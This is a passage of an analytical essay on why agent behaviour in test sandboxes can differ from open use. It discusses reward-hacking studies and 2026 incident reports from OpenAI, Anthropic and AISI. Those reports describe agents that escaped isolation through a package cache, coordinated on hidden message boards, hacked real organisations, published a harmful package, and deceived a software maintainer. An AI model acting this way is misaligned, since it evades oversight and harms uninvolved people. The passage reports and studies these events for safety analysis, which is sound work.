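If both premises hold, N has to be larger outside. The second premise is hard to doubt. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, survey the environments that researchers build for AI agents and note that hand-built simulations cover only a limited range of scenarios. They also find that researchers have good ways of checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to check whether it is varied, complex or true to life.

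The number of combinations grows faster than the number of objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects software tests. They gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating system kernel, each with a specification and a set of tests the agent could see. The visible tests checked one function at a time. A hidden set checked the same functions in combination, as a real user would need them, and required nothing beyond the specification.

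Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the program. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. No gap exceeded 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 points for programs over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, though.

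Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the user wanted. Some cases clearly fit this definition, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the parts of a large program work together would produce the same gap. In either case, someone who had only the visible tests would overestimate how well the program works.

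### A thousand clean runs and a million uses

A system also runs more times in open use than in testing. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no surprises, the surprise rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or about 3,000 surprises in a million uses. At that confidence level, the upper limit after n clean runs is about 3/n, so the designer needs about three million clean runs to expect at most one surprise in a million uses.

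Those 3,000 surprises can happen even if nothing in the kitchen changes. The chance of trouble per run may stay the same from the first run to the millionth while the total grows. The benefits grow in proportion, so the number of runs alone is no reason to worry about dropped spoons. The number matters a great deal when a single event would be unacceptable. An accident with a one in a million chance per run will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 runs, but has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a million runs.

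A longer run is more likely to go wrong. If one step in 1,000 fails, a run of 10 steps has a 1 percent chance of at least one failure, and a run of 500 steps has a 39 percent chance.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Developers often test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before it handles billions a day. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query would produce the unwanted behavior, rather than recording only whether it did. They estimated this either by collecting many answers to the same query or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

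Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones increase in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. According to a standard result about extreme values, under fairly general conditions,

−log(−log Q(n)) = c log n + d

for large n, where c and d are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behavior and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on this formula it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase. The worst query in 100,000 would then have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60, although nobody saw the behavior in the test.

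They tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, as were 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. On multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

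This is useful progress on the problem of scale. The method covers deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and Jones and colleagues expect it to extend further. But a designer has to name a behavior before estimating its probability, so the method could forecast dropped cups but not an accident nobody has imagined. The Good–Turing estimate covers unimagined kinds of event, but it gives only their total probability. The test queries also have to come from the same source as the later ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't.

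### People who look for the gap

People can break that last assumption on purpose. Imagine a café that gives a free coffee to anyone whose cup the robot spills. In testing, one cup in 1,000 had a spoon propped against the rim in a way that makes the robot tip it. Once customers notice, they may prop a spoon that way in one cup in 20. The number of omitted features hasn't changed, but this one now causes spills fifty times as often.

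If some people gain from an agent's mistakes and can learn which conditions cause them, passing a random test gives little protection, because an attacker needs only one weakness that works, however rarely it came up in the test. People with no bad intentions can have a similar effect. For example, a family that sees how well the robot carries cups may start asking it to carry hot soup.

These premises are true of many systems on the internet but of few kitchens. People also adapt in ways that narrow the gap. For example, most families would learn to take the spoons out.

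### Agents that change their surroundings

An agent can create conditions its designer never studied just by doing its job well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens when developers train language models on a score. Early in training, a high score usually means good work. Strong optimization then moves the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the scoring system, and the score stops tracking quality.

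*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the danger mathematically. It represents a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about, and more of any attribute is better. The person's satisfaction, U, depends on all L attributes, but the robot maximizes an objective that depends on only J of them, with J less than L. Increasing any attribute uses more resources, and total resource use may not exceed a fixed limit, which forces trade-offs. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

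Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective. This may be harmless if the minimum is acceptable.

The second theorem gives conditions under which a robot with an incomplete objective will eventually push satisfaction below any given level, however low. This happens if, for every level, the possible states that are at least that good fit inside a bounded region, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Moving far enough in any direction then leads somewhere either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Conversely, if the states do not fit inside a bounded region for some level, there is an incomplete objective that a robot can pursue to the end while satisfaction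 keeps returning to that level.

Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition when each attribute contributes separately to satisfaction and to cost. More exactly, the satisfaction gained per unit of cost must shrink toward zero as an attribute increases, and a further unit must never become almost free. In a small case that fits, a family cares about the robot's speed x and its gentleness y, with

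U = (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ), x + y ≤ 2

The robot's objective is speed alone, and it starts out slow and gentle.

| Speed | Gentleness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.77 |
| 5 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 7 | −5 | −146.4 |

The first increase in speed makes the family happier, because the robot was slower than it needed to be. Every increase after that does harm, and the harm has no limit as long as gentleness can keep falling. If gentleness cannot go below zero, the robot stops at the third row, and the family is as happy as it was at the start.

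How much the theorem should worry anyone therefore depends on how low satisfaction can fall. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total satisfaction is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes go into the objective, satisfaction first rises and later falls below its starting point. But the limit on the squares keeps the total from ever going below −20. Real losses have limits too, since a robot can break only the cups that exist, but the losses from a powerful agent might be very large.

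### Remedies, and what the person has to know

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to have the robot keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. They admit that this is hard to arrange when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. For example, if the cup robot were told to leave everything else in the kitchen as it was, it would still need some way to detect that a spoon had moved.

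The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. At each stage, the person names the attributes whose increase would currently add the most satisfaction per unit of resources used. In the table's first row, a little more speed is worth about seven times as much as a little more gentleness, so the person asks for speed. In the second row they are worth the same, so the person stops the robot. This remedy reliably helps only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off at once. Using both remedies together leads to the best possible state.

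The person in this model can see the whole state of the world and knows how much they care about each attribute. Their only difficulty is getting all of that into the robot's objective. Revising the objective therefore suits a designer who left out gentleness because it was hard to measure. If the designer never thought of gentleness, revision helps only after something breaks and draws attention to it.

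### Whether stronger optimizers do worse

Several later results support the idea that optimization can go too far. In a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, summarized in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), more capable agents exploited flawed objectives more effectively, and the true result dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of ability. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall across a wide range of simulated environments and proposed stopping training before the fall begins. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

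The damage from optimizing a measure depends partly on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error. Choosing higher scores does little damage if the errors follow a bell curve, but it can make the true result worse if very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose 10,000 circuits have a true quality between 0 and 10, and ten of them have an error of +100 because they pick up radio. Those ten get the highest scores, so selecting for a high score does no better on average than choosing at random, and it does harm if circuits that pick up radio also tend to be poor. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimization as going gradually from useless to harmful as the errors become more extreme. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also allows for cases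 in which the measure and the goal stay correlated however hard one optimizes.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general claim about very capable agents that pursue a fixed objective for outcomes. In one of its examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its safety tests. The designer could forbid this trick, or any other single trick, after learning of it, but there are too many to list in advance.

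They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's wishes a safe objective has to contain:

bits ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, where the average is over the environments the designer considers possible. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between a safe level of value and the level an agent would reach by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If these levels are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is also one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits.

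That is half a megabyte, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, because a full description of one outcome might fill terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are, so the bound becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, except within groups of similar outcomes. People's wishes are more regular than that, since someone who minds a cracked stove top probably minds a cracked table too.

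Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had models play simple grid games with a visible score and a hidden one that reflected what the designer wanted. In one game, taking a shortcut through a hazardous area loses points only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. Training smaller models on the visible score widened the difference, because they found a strategy that earned points and settled on it before trying safer ones.

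The prompts left out the purpose of each game, so some of this was a failure to guess that purpose. In a boat race, telling one model that its goal was to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of about 45. A reasoning model without that hint scored 48.

In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests, though even the best still had one. Ability helps an agent exploit omissions, but it also helps the agent work out what the designer meant, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the task. More attempts are not the same as more ability. Longer searches in SpecBench did not remove the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

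*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the experimental evidence on reward hacking as consistent but weak. In one of the two experiments it reviews, researchers trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, and some models then rewrote their own reward. They did so in less than 1 percent of trials, and such training may never occur naturally. However, neither of two attempts to train the behavior away eliminated it.

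### What narrows the gap

A sandbox has faults of its own, like the loose tile in the practice kitchen, so the argument from two lists is often wrong to assume that everything omitted from the sandbox is also present outside. Li and colleagues describe environments in which a neural network generates whatever the agent observes. Such a network could show a cup in the wrong place, which cannot happen in a real kitchen. The answers that the fake compiler looked up were likewise useful only in the test. Such faults do no direct harm outside, but an agent that has learned to rely on one may perform badly without it.

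Designers also learn from use. Suppose each omitted feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing trouble in a run, and the designer permanently corrects the model the first time it does. Of 100 such features, about 37 remain after 1,000 runs and fewer than one after 5,000. New omissions also appear, for example when the family buys a kettle or gets a cat. If one appears every 100 runs on average, the number of omissions settles at about 10, where the designer corrects them as fast as new ones appear. If one appears every 500 runs, the number settles at about 2. The practice kitchen's five omissions fall between these figures, so the gap in open use can be larger or smaller than in the sandbox, depending on how fast the kitchen changes.

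This calculation favors features that cause frequent, minor trouble. A feature that matters once in a million runs will probably stay unlisted for as long as the robot works in the kitchen. A designer also cannot learn much from an accident that destroys the kitchen. A thousand robots that report to the same designer gather experience a thousand times as fast, but they also share every mistake until somebody corrects it.

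A company can also restrict an agent to conditions it has studied. It might sell the cup robot only to cafés that use one kind of cup and wash the spoons separately. This reduces the risk without anyone having to list what could go wrong elsewhere. Limiting the agent's ability works similarly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even an objective containing very little information can produce a better result than no agent at all, as long as the designer limits how hard the agent optimizes it. Both restrictions give up some of the benefit of open use.

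Finally, open environments contain people outside the test who can respond when something goes wrong. A child sees the spoon fall and picks it up, a customer complains, and an insurer or a regulator asks the maker to explain. A simulation running overnight may have nobody watching it. This protection depends on the damage being visible and slow enough for people to respond, which is the same condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed for revising an objective.

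### Agents that notice something new

An agent could itself narrow the gap by noticing that a situation is unfamiliar and then stopping, asking or learning. The usual approach is to compare what the agent observes with what it expected and raise an alarm when the difference is large. But when new situations are rare, most of the alarms can be false. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains something new, and an alarm goes off in 90 percent of those runs and 5 percent of ordinary ones. In 100,000 runs there would be 90 correct alarms and nearly 5,000 false ones, and a family using the agent would soon ignore them all.

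An alarm of this kind also detects only what differs from earlier experience. The radio waves in Layzell's laboratory were probably there from the first day, so the detector would have treated them as normal.

Agents from the past two years have coped unevenly with unfamiliar conditions. One of Çağatan and Zhao's grid games tests whether an agent can still reach its goal when the position of a lava field changes. The best possible score is about 40, but GPT-5-mini averaged −34 and the strongest of the four models averaged −7. GPT-5-mini walked around the lava correctly in one episode, but in another it misjudged where the gap was and stepped into the lava. The same models did nearly perfectly in a game about avoiding water, so they could understand a grid, but not reliably.

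Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested something closer to the spoon in the cup. Each of their 205 scenarios contains a requirement that the user does not mention, such as protecting someone's privacy, but that the agent can discover by looking around. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios. The results date from February 2026, and newer models may well do better. In open use, an agent can at least look around without its designer having listed what it might find.

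Learning continuously is a separate difficulty. Lewandowski and colleagues, who argued that an agent is always smaller than its world, also built a task in which an agent's changing behavior keeps creating new situations for it. Ordinary nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear ones kept adapting better as they grew larger. The task is artificial, so the results are weak evidence about robots or software agents, but they suggest that making a network bigger is not enough to keep it learning.

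Language-model agents can also adapt without changes to the network. Li and colleagues describe agents that store records of past attempts and consult them later. They also describe training environments that become harder or more varied as the agent improves. An agent with a memory of past attempts could record that the Joneses leave spoons in their cups, but it would still have to connect the crack in the stove top with the spoon.

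### The word "necessarily"

Of the three measures, only the count of omitted features gives much support to the claim that the gap must widen. If the open environment contains everything in the sandbox and more, and the designer leaves out some of the new features and learns nothing, the count rises by definition. But these conditions may not hold, since the sandbox may have faults that the open environment lacks, and the designer may learn about omitted features from accident reports.

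No comparable argument works for the chance of trouble or the expected loss. More omissions raise the chance only if some of them matter often enough, and a million uses multiply the total loss without changing the loss per use. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, loss must follow when a robot optimizes a fixed, incomplete objective to the end, nobody revises that objective, and something valuable can decline a long way. The theorem would apply equally in a sandbox that met those conditions.

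The Smiths' kitchen is a counterexample to the claim that the gap necessarily widens in open use, but it does not show that the gap usually stays small. Whether it does depends on how often unlisted features matter in actual kitchens, streets and computer networks, how much damage they do, and how quickly anyone finds out.

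## Evidence from test environments, robots and roads

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each reported that AI agents had acted against real people or organizations during tests. All three were measuring how well agents can hack, using capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data, the flag. They had also switched off some of the safeguards that normally block hacking, so they could see what the agents could do without them. Each organization had relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

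### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes on virtual computers. Some tasks need extra software, so the agents could install packages through Artifactory, a commercial program that OpenAI hosted on its own network. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described this as a highly isolated environment, with network access only for installing packages. The agents were also supposed to work without communicating with each other.

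Artifactory provided packages, which it downloaded through its own internet connection. It could also store files that one agent left and other agents could read. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used it as a shared message board and as a route to the internet.

OpenAI's July description called the software a "proxy and cache". A cache stores data, and a proxy fetches it on someone else's behalf. The designers therefore knew about the component and both of its functions, but had not allowed for what an agent could do with them. Kauffman's point about the uses of a screwdriver applies here, although storage is probably the first use of a cache that anyone would list. The route to the internet was harder to foresee because it depended on unreported flaws in the software.

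An agent left the first note on May 12, asking whether others had a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet. In late May, an internal team noticed the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access. The next warning came on July 4, when heavy agent activity crashed the service, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board. OpenAI removed exposed credentials, rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the messages, and then restarted the tests.

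By July 8 the agents had a new message board. In the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mostly to look for ways to pass the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to discover the agents' activity on its own network, and a day later OpenAI connected that activity with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

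OpenAI's omission first caused trouble about six weeks before the crash, but the company did not correct it then. The repair that followed the crash also left the omission in place. A surprise leads to a correction only if somebody notices it, recognizes what it means and tells whoever can change the system.

Besides OpenAI's omission, the agents had a false belief about the scoring. Many already had the right flag, which they had obtained by cheating. But they had read the public description of the test, ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the extra attacks added nothing to their scores.

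Difficult tasks played a large part in the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, independently investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, so the evidence about what the agents did is strong. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the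 planned remedies. Nearly all its data start on July 7, so the account of the missed warning in May comes from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI has built more isolated sandboxes and further restricted internet access. It also requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, is trained or tested with tools. OpenAI already had such monitors but did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitors may also catch agents that exploit the next omission, provided that the agents' reasoning reveals what they are doing.

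### The open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic had told its Claude models that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But Irregular, an outside company, had built some of the environments, and the machines in those were connected to the internet. Neither company knew this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

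Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In one incident, which spanned four runs, the agent attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In another, the agent published a harmful package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry's security system removed it. In the third, an agent broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic started the review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

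The review itself missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in September. Staff had found the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking. The first search had covered runs in which Anthropic believed an agent could have reached the internet. The wider search looked for signs of a connection in the transcripts themselves, such as public internet addresses, so it depended less on beliefs about the setup. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

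Anthropic had put its false assumption in the agents' instructions. In July it thought that this largely explained their behavior, since an agent told that it has no internet access may reasonably take a real website for part of the exercise. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers restarted one of the agents, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. It had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

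A false statement about the environment therefore does not fully explain these incidents, and for Mythos 5 it explains less than Anthropic first thought. But Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened without the open connection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the agent as it works. Instructions should also tell the agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the old wording is a domain assumption, which becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, while the new wording is part of the specification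 and applies either way.

Anthropic also found other faulty sandbox configurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. These would add to a count of omitted features, but they caused no outside loss, so anyone who learns about omissions only from accidents would miss them.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and found no evidence in a first pass that agents had hacked third parties. Such negative results are useful because organizations that find an incident have more reason to publish than those that find nothing.

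### Deliberate access at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government, had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents needed to download tools, and the testers wanted to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. The testers did not expect the agents to use the connection against real people. They did not forbid this, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

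AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm to anyone. The out-of-scope actions began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

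AISI's model of the environment included the internet and its users, but AISI misjudged what the agents would do there. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it says that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports the argument that a feature may matter only to a stronger agent. Maintainers of public software had always been on the internet, but the testers had no reason to worry about them until an agent could plausibly try to deceive one.

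The results for each model suggest that factors other than ability also mattered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5, and the other figures are derived from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

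GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it did much less here than Mythos 5. After no incidents in 44 independent runs, the true rate could still be nearly 7 percent, and these runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The agents at OpenAI also ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service. Estimates that assume independent runs, such as Good–Turing, would be unreliable in both cases.

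In some runs, a mistake in the exercise's instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This cannot be the whole explanation, because other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently. These results are hard to interpret because the people in a recreation really are simulated, so an agent can reach a true conclusion by the same bad reasoning that misled it in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend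 that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence even if the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation.

AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, which used to be standard in this kind of test. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This resembles the approach behind the seL4 proof, which allowed a program to do anything the system let it do. If the controls hold, AISI will no longer need to predict what an agent would do with an unrestricted connection.

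### Why 0.004 percent and 8 percent do not compare

Anthropic's first review found trouble in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004 percent. AISI found it in 10 of 122, or about 8 percent, which is some 1,900 times as high. Anthropic believed its environments were closed, while AISI's were open, but the gap between the two rates is not enough to conclude that open environments are far more dangerous.

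But Anthropic's agents had an open connection in all six of the runs that went wrong, although the designer had assumed those environments were closed. Anthropic included the other 141,000 runs in the total because it thought an agent could have obtained access in them, but they may not all have had an open connection. If 600 runs had one, 1 percent of those went wrong. If only 60 did, the rate was 10 percent, which is higher than AISI's.

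The two organizations also counted different things. Anthropic counted cases in which an agent gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, while AISI counted actions outside the scope of the test, including failed attempts. AISI's most serious case was a failed attempt, so Anthropic's definition would have excluded it.

The tasks and models differed as well. Anthropic's total comes from its cybersecurity evaluations in general, whereas AISI ran one kind of exercise and used Mythos 5 in more than a third of its runs. In the same environment, AISI's rate would have been 21 percent if it had tested only Mythos 5, and zero if it had tested only the five models that caused no trouble.

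A failure rate per run depends on how long the runs last, because longer runs are more likely to go wrong. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The choice of total affects the rate even more. Seven bad runs out of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search is 0.0000015 percent, but that total includes a huge number of tasks in which no agent had any reason to attack anything.

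A fair comparison would randomly assign the same models to open and closed versions of the same tasks and count the same kind of event in each. These investigations began in response to accidents, so they were not designed this way.

The incidents do support some of the arguments for a widening gap. OpenAI's package service and AISI's internet access became dangerous once agents were able and inclined to exploit them. Anthropic's six runs show that a large number of runs can expose a fault that doesn't appear in most of them. The message boards show that agents can create conditions their designers never studied.

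These incidents don't show whether the gap is larger in open use than in testing, because they all happened in tests with safeguards switched off. This particular danger may even be smaller in open use. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. AISI also knows of no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the organizations that Anthropic's agents broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

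### Robots in simulation and in reality

Robotics researchers can make the comparison missing from the hacking tests, because they can give the same controller the same task in a simulator and on a physical robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this with controllers trained on recordings of real robots. To make the simulation resemble the laboratory, they put photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects, matched the objects' surfaces to real ones, and tuned the simulated arm to respond to commands as the real arm did. One task was to pick up a Coke can.

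| Controller | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 86% | 85% |
| RT-2-X | 79% | 91% |
| RT-1-X | 57% | 76% |
| Octo-Base | 17% | 29% |

Three of the four did better in reality than in simulation, by 12 to 19 percentage points. This is not surprising, since they had been trained on data from real cameras and real arms. A controller trained in simulation usually does worse on the real machine, because friction, delays and camera noise differ from those in the simulation.

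The simulation was better at comparing controllers than at predicting how often each would succeed. The four ranked in nearly the same order in simulation as in reality, with only the top two reversed. But the simulation's estimate of RT-1-X's success rate was off by 19 points.

Designers who train a robot in simulation often vary properties such as friction, weight and lighting at random, so that the real world resembles one more variation. OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to manipulate a Rubik's cube (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). The hand could still work when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or prodded it with a toy giraffe, none of which had been in the simulation. If a controller has learned to recover from being pushed, the designer doesn't have to list every object that might push it. But this works only for surprises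 whose effects resemble the variations in training, and the designer still chooses what to vary.

A simulator can also have faults with no physical counterpart. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment from the 1990s in which Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller had to stop the plane without applying too much force. Some of the evolved controllers got perfect scores by applying a force that would have wrecked a real aircraft. The number was too large for the computer to store, so it overflowed and the simulator recorded the force as zero.

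In the physical world, a very large braking force never counts as zero, as it could in the simulator. Moving the controller out of the simulator therefore reduces the number of omitted features by one, but the loss rises sharply.

Paired trials in simulation and reality give good evidence about how a change of environment affects an agent. They show that performance can rise or fall, and that a simulator can be wrong by enough to matter. They cannot show much about open use, because the physical tests usually take place in a laboratory where researchers have chosen the table, the can and the lighting, and little happens that they did not plan. That setting is nearly as closed as the simulation, so the trials measure how performance changes when an agent moves from one restricted environment to another.

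### Roads

Driverless cars operate in an open environment, but their designers formally define the conditions in which the cars are meant to work. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A company might restrict its cars to the city streets of Phoenix, in any weather except snow. The car has to drive without human help within the domain, but the company doesn't promise that it will work elsewhere.

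A description of such a domain is much shorter than a list of everything on a road, but the car has to be able to recognize the domain. A company can keep its cars out of Denver with a map, but to stay out of a road closure that started ten minutes ago, a car has to detect and interpret the cones, the signs or the police officer.

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car has failed. For example, the software may misinterpret an image from a camera that is working perfectly. The standard divides possible driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

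| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light rain that the system handles | Low sun that dazzles a camera |
| Unknown | A harmless situation nobody has considered | A dangerous situation nobody has considered |

The handbrake that could release when the air conditioning raised the engine speed would have belonged in the bottom right cell until somebody noticed the connection. Developers can test a known hazard directly and change the design or restrict the domain, but they can only search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances, generating unusual combinations in a simulator and studying incidents. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that no unknown hazards are left, so it treats an incomplete list as normal.

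In November 2026, several of Waymo's driverless taxis entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

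The same Fortune article reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. This figure depends on which human drivers Waymo treated as comparable.

The closure is consistent with that figure. The analysis ended in June, and a later one would not have counted the closure either, because it led to no injuries. A car can misread its surroundings fairly often and still rarely hurt anyone if it drives slowly, keeps its distance and brakes early. Injury crashes measure the gap by the loss it causes, while the closure is evidence of how often the cars meet something they cannot handle.

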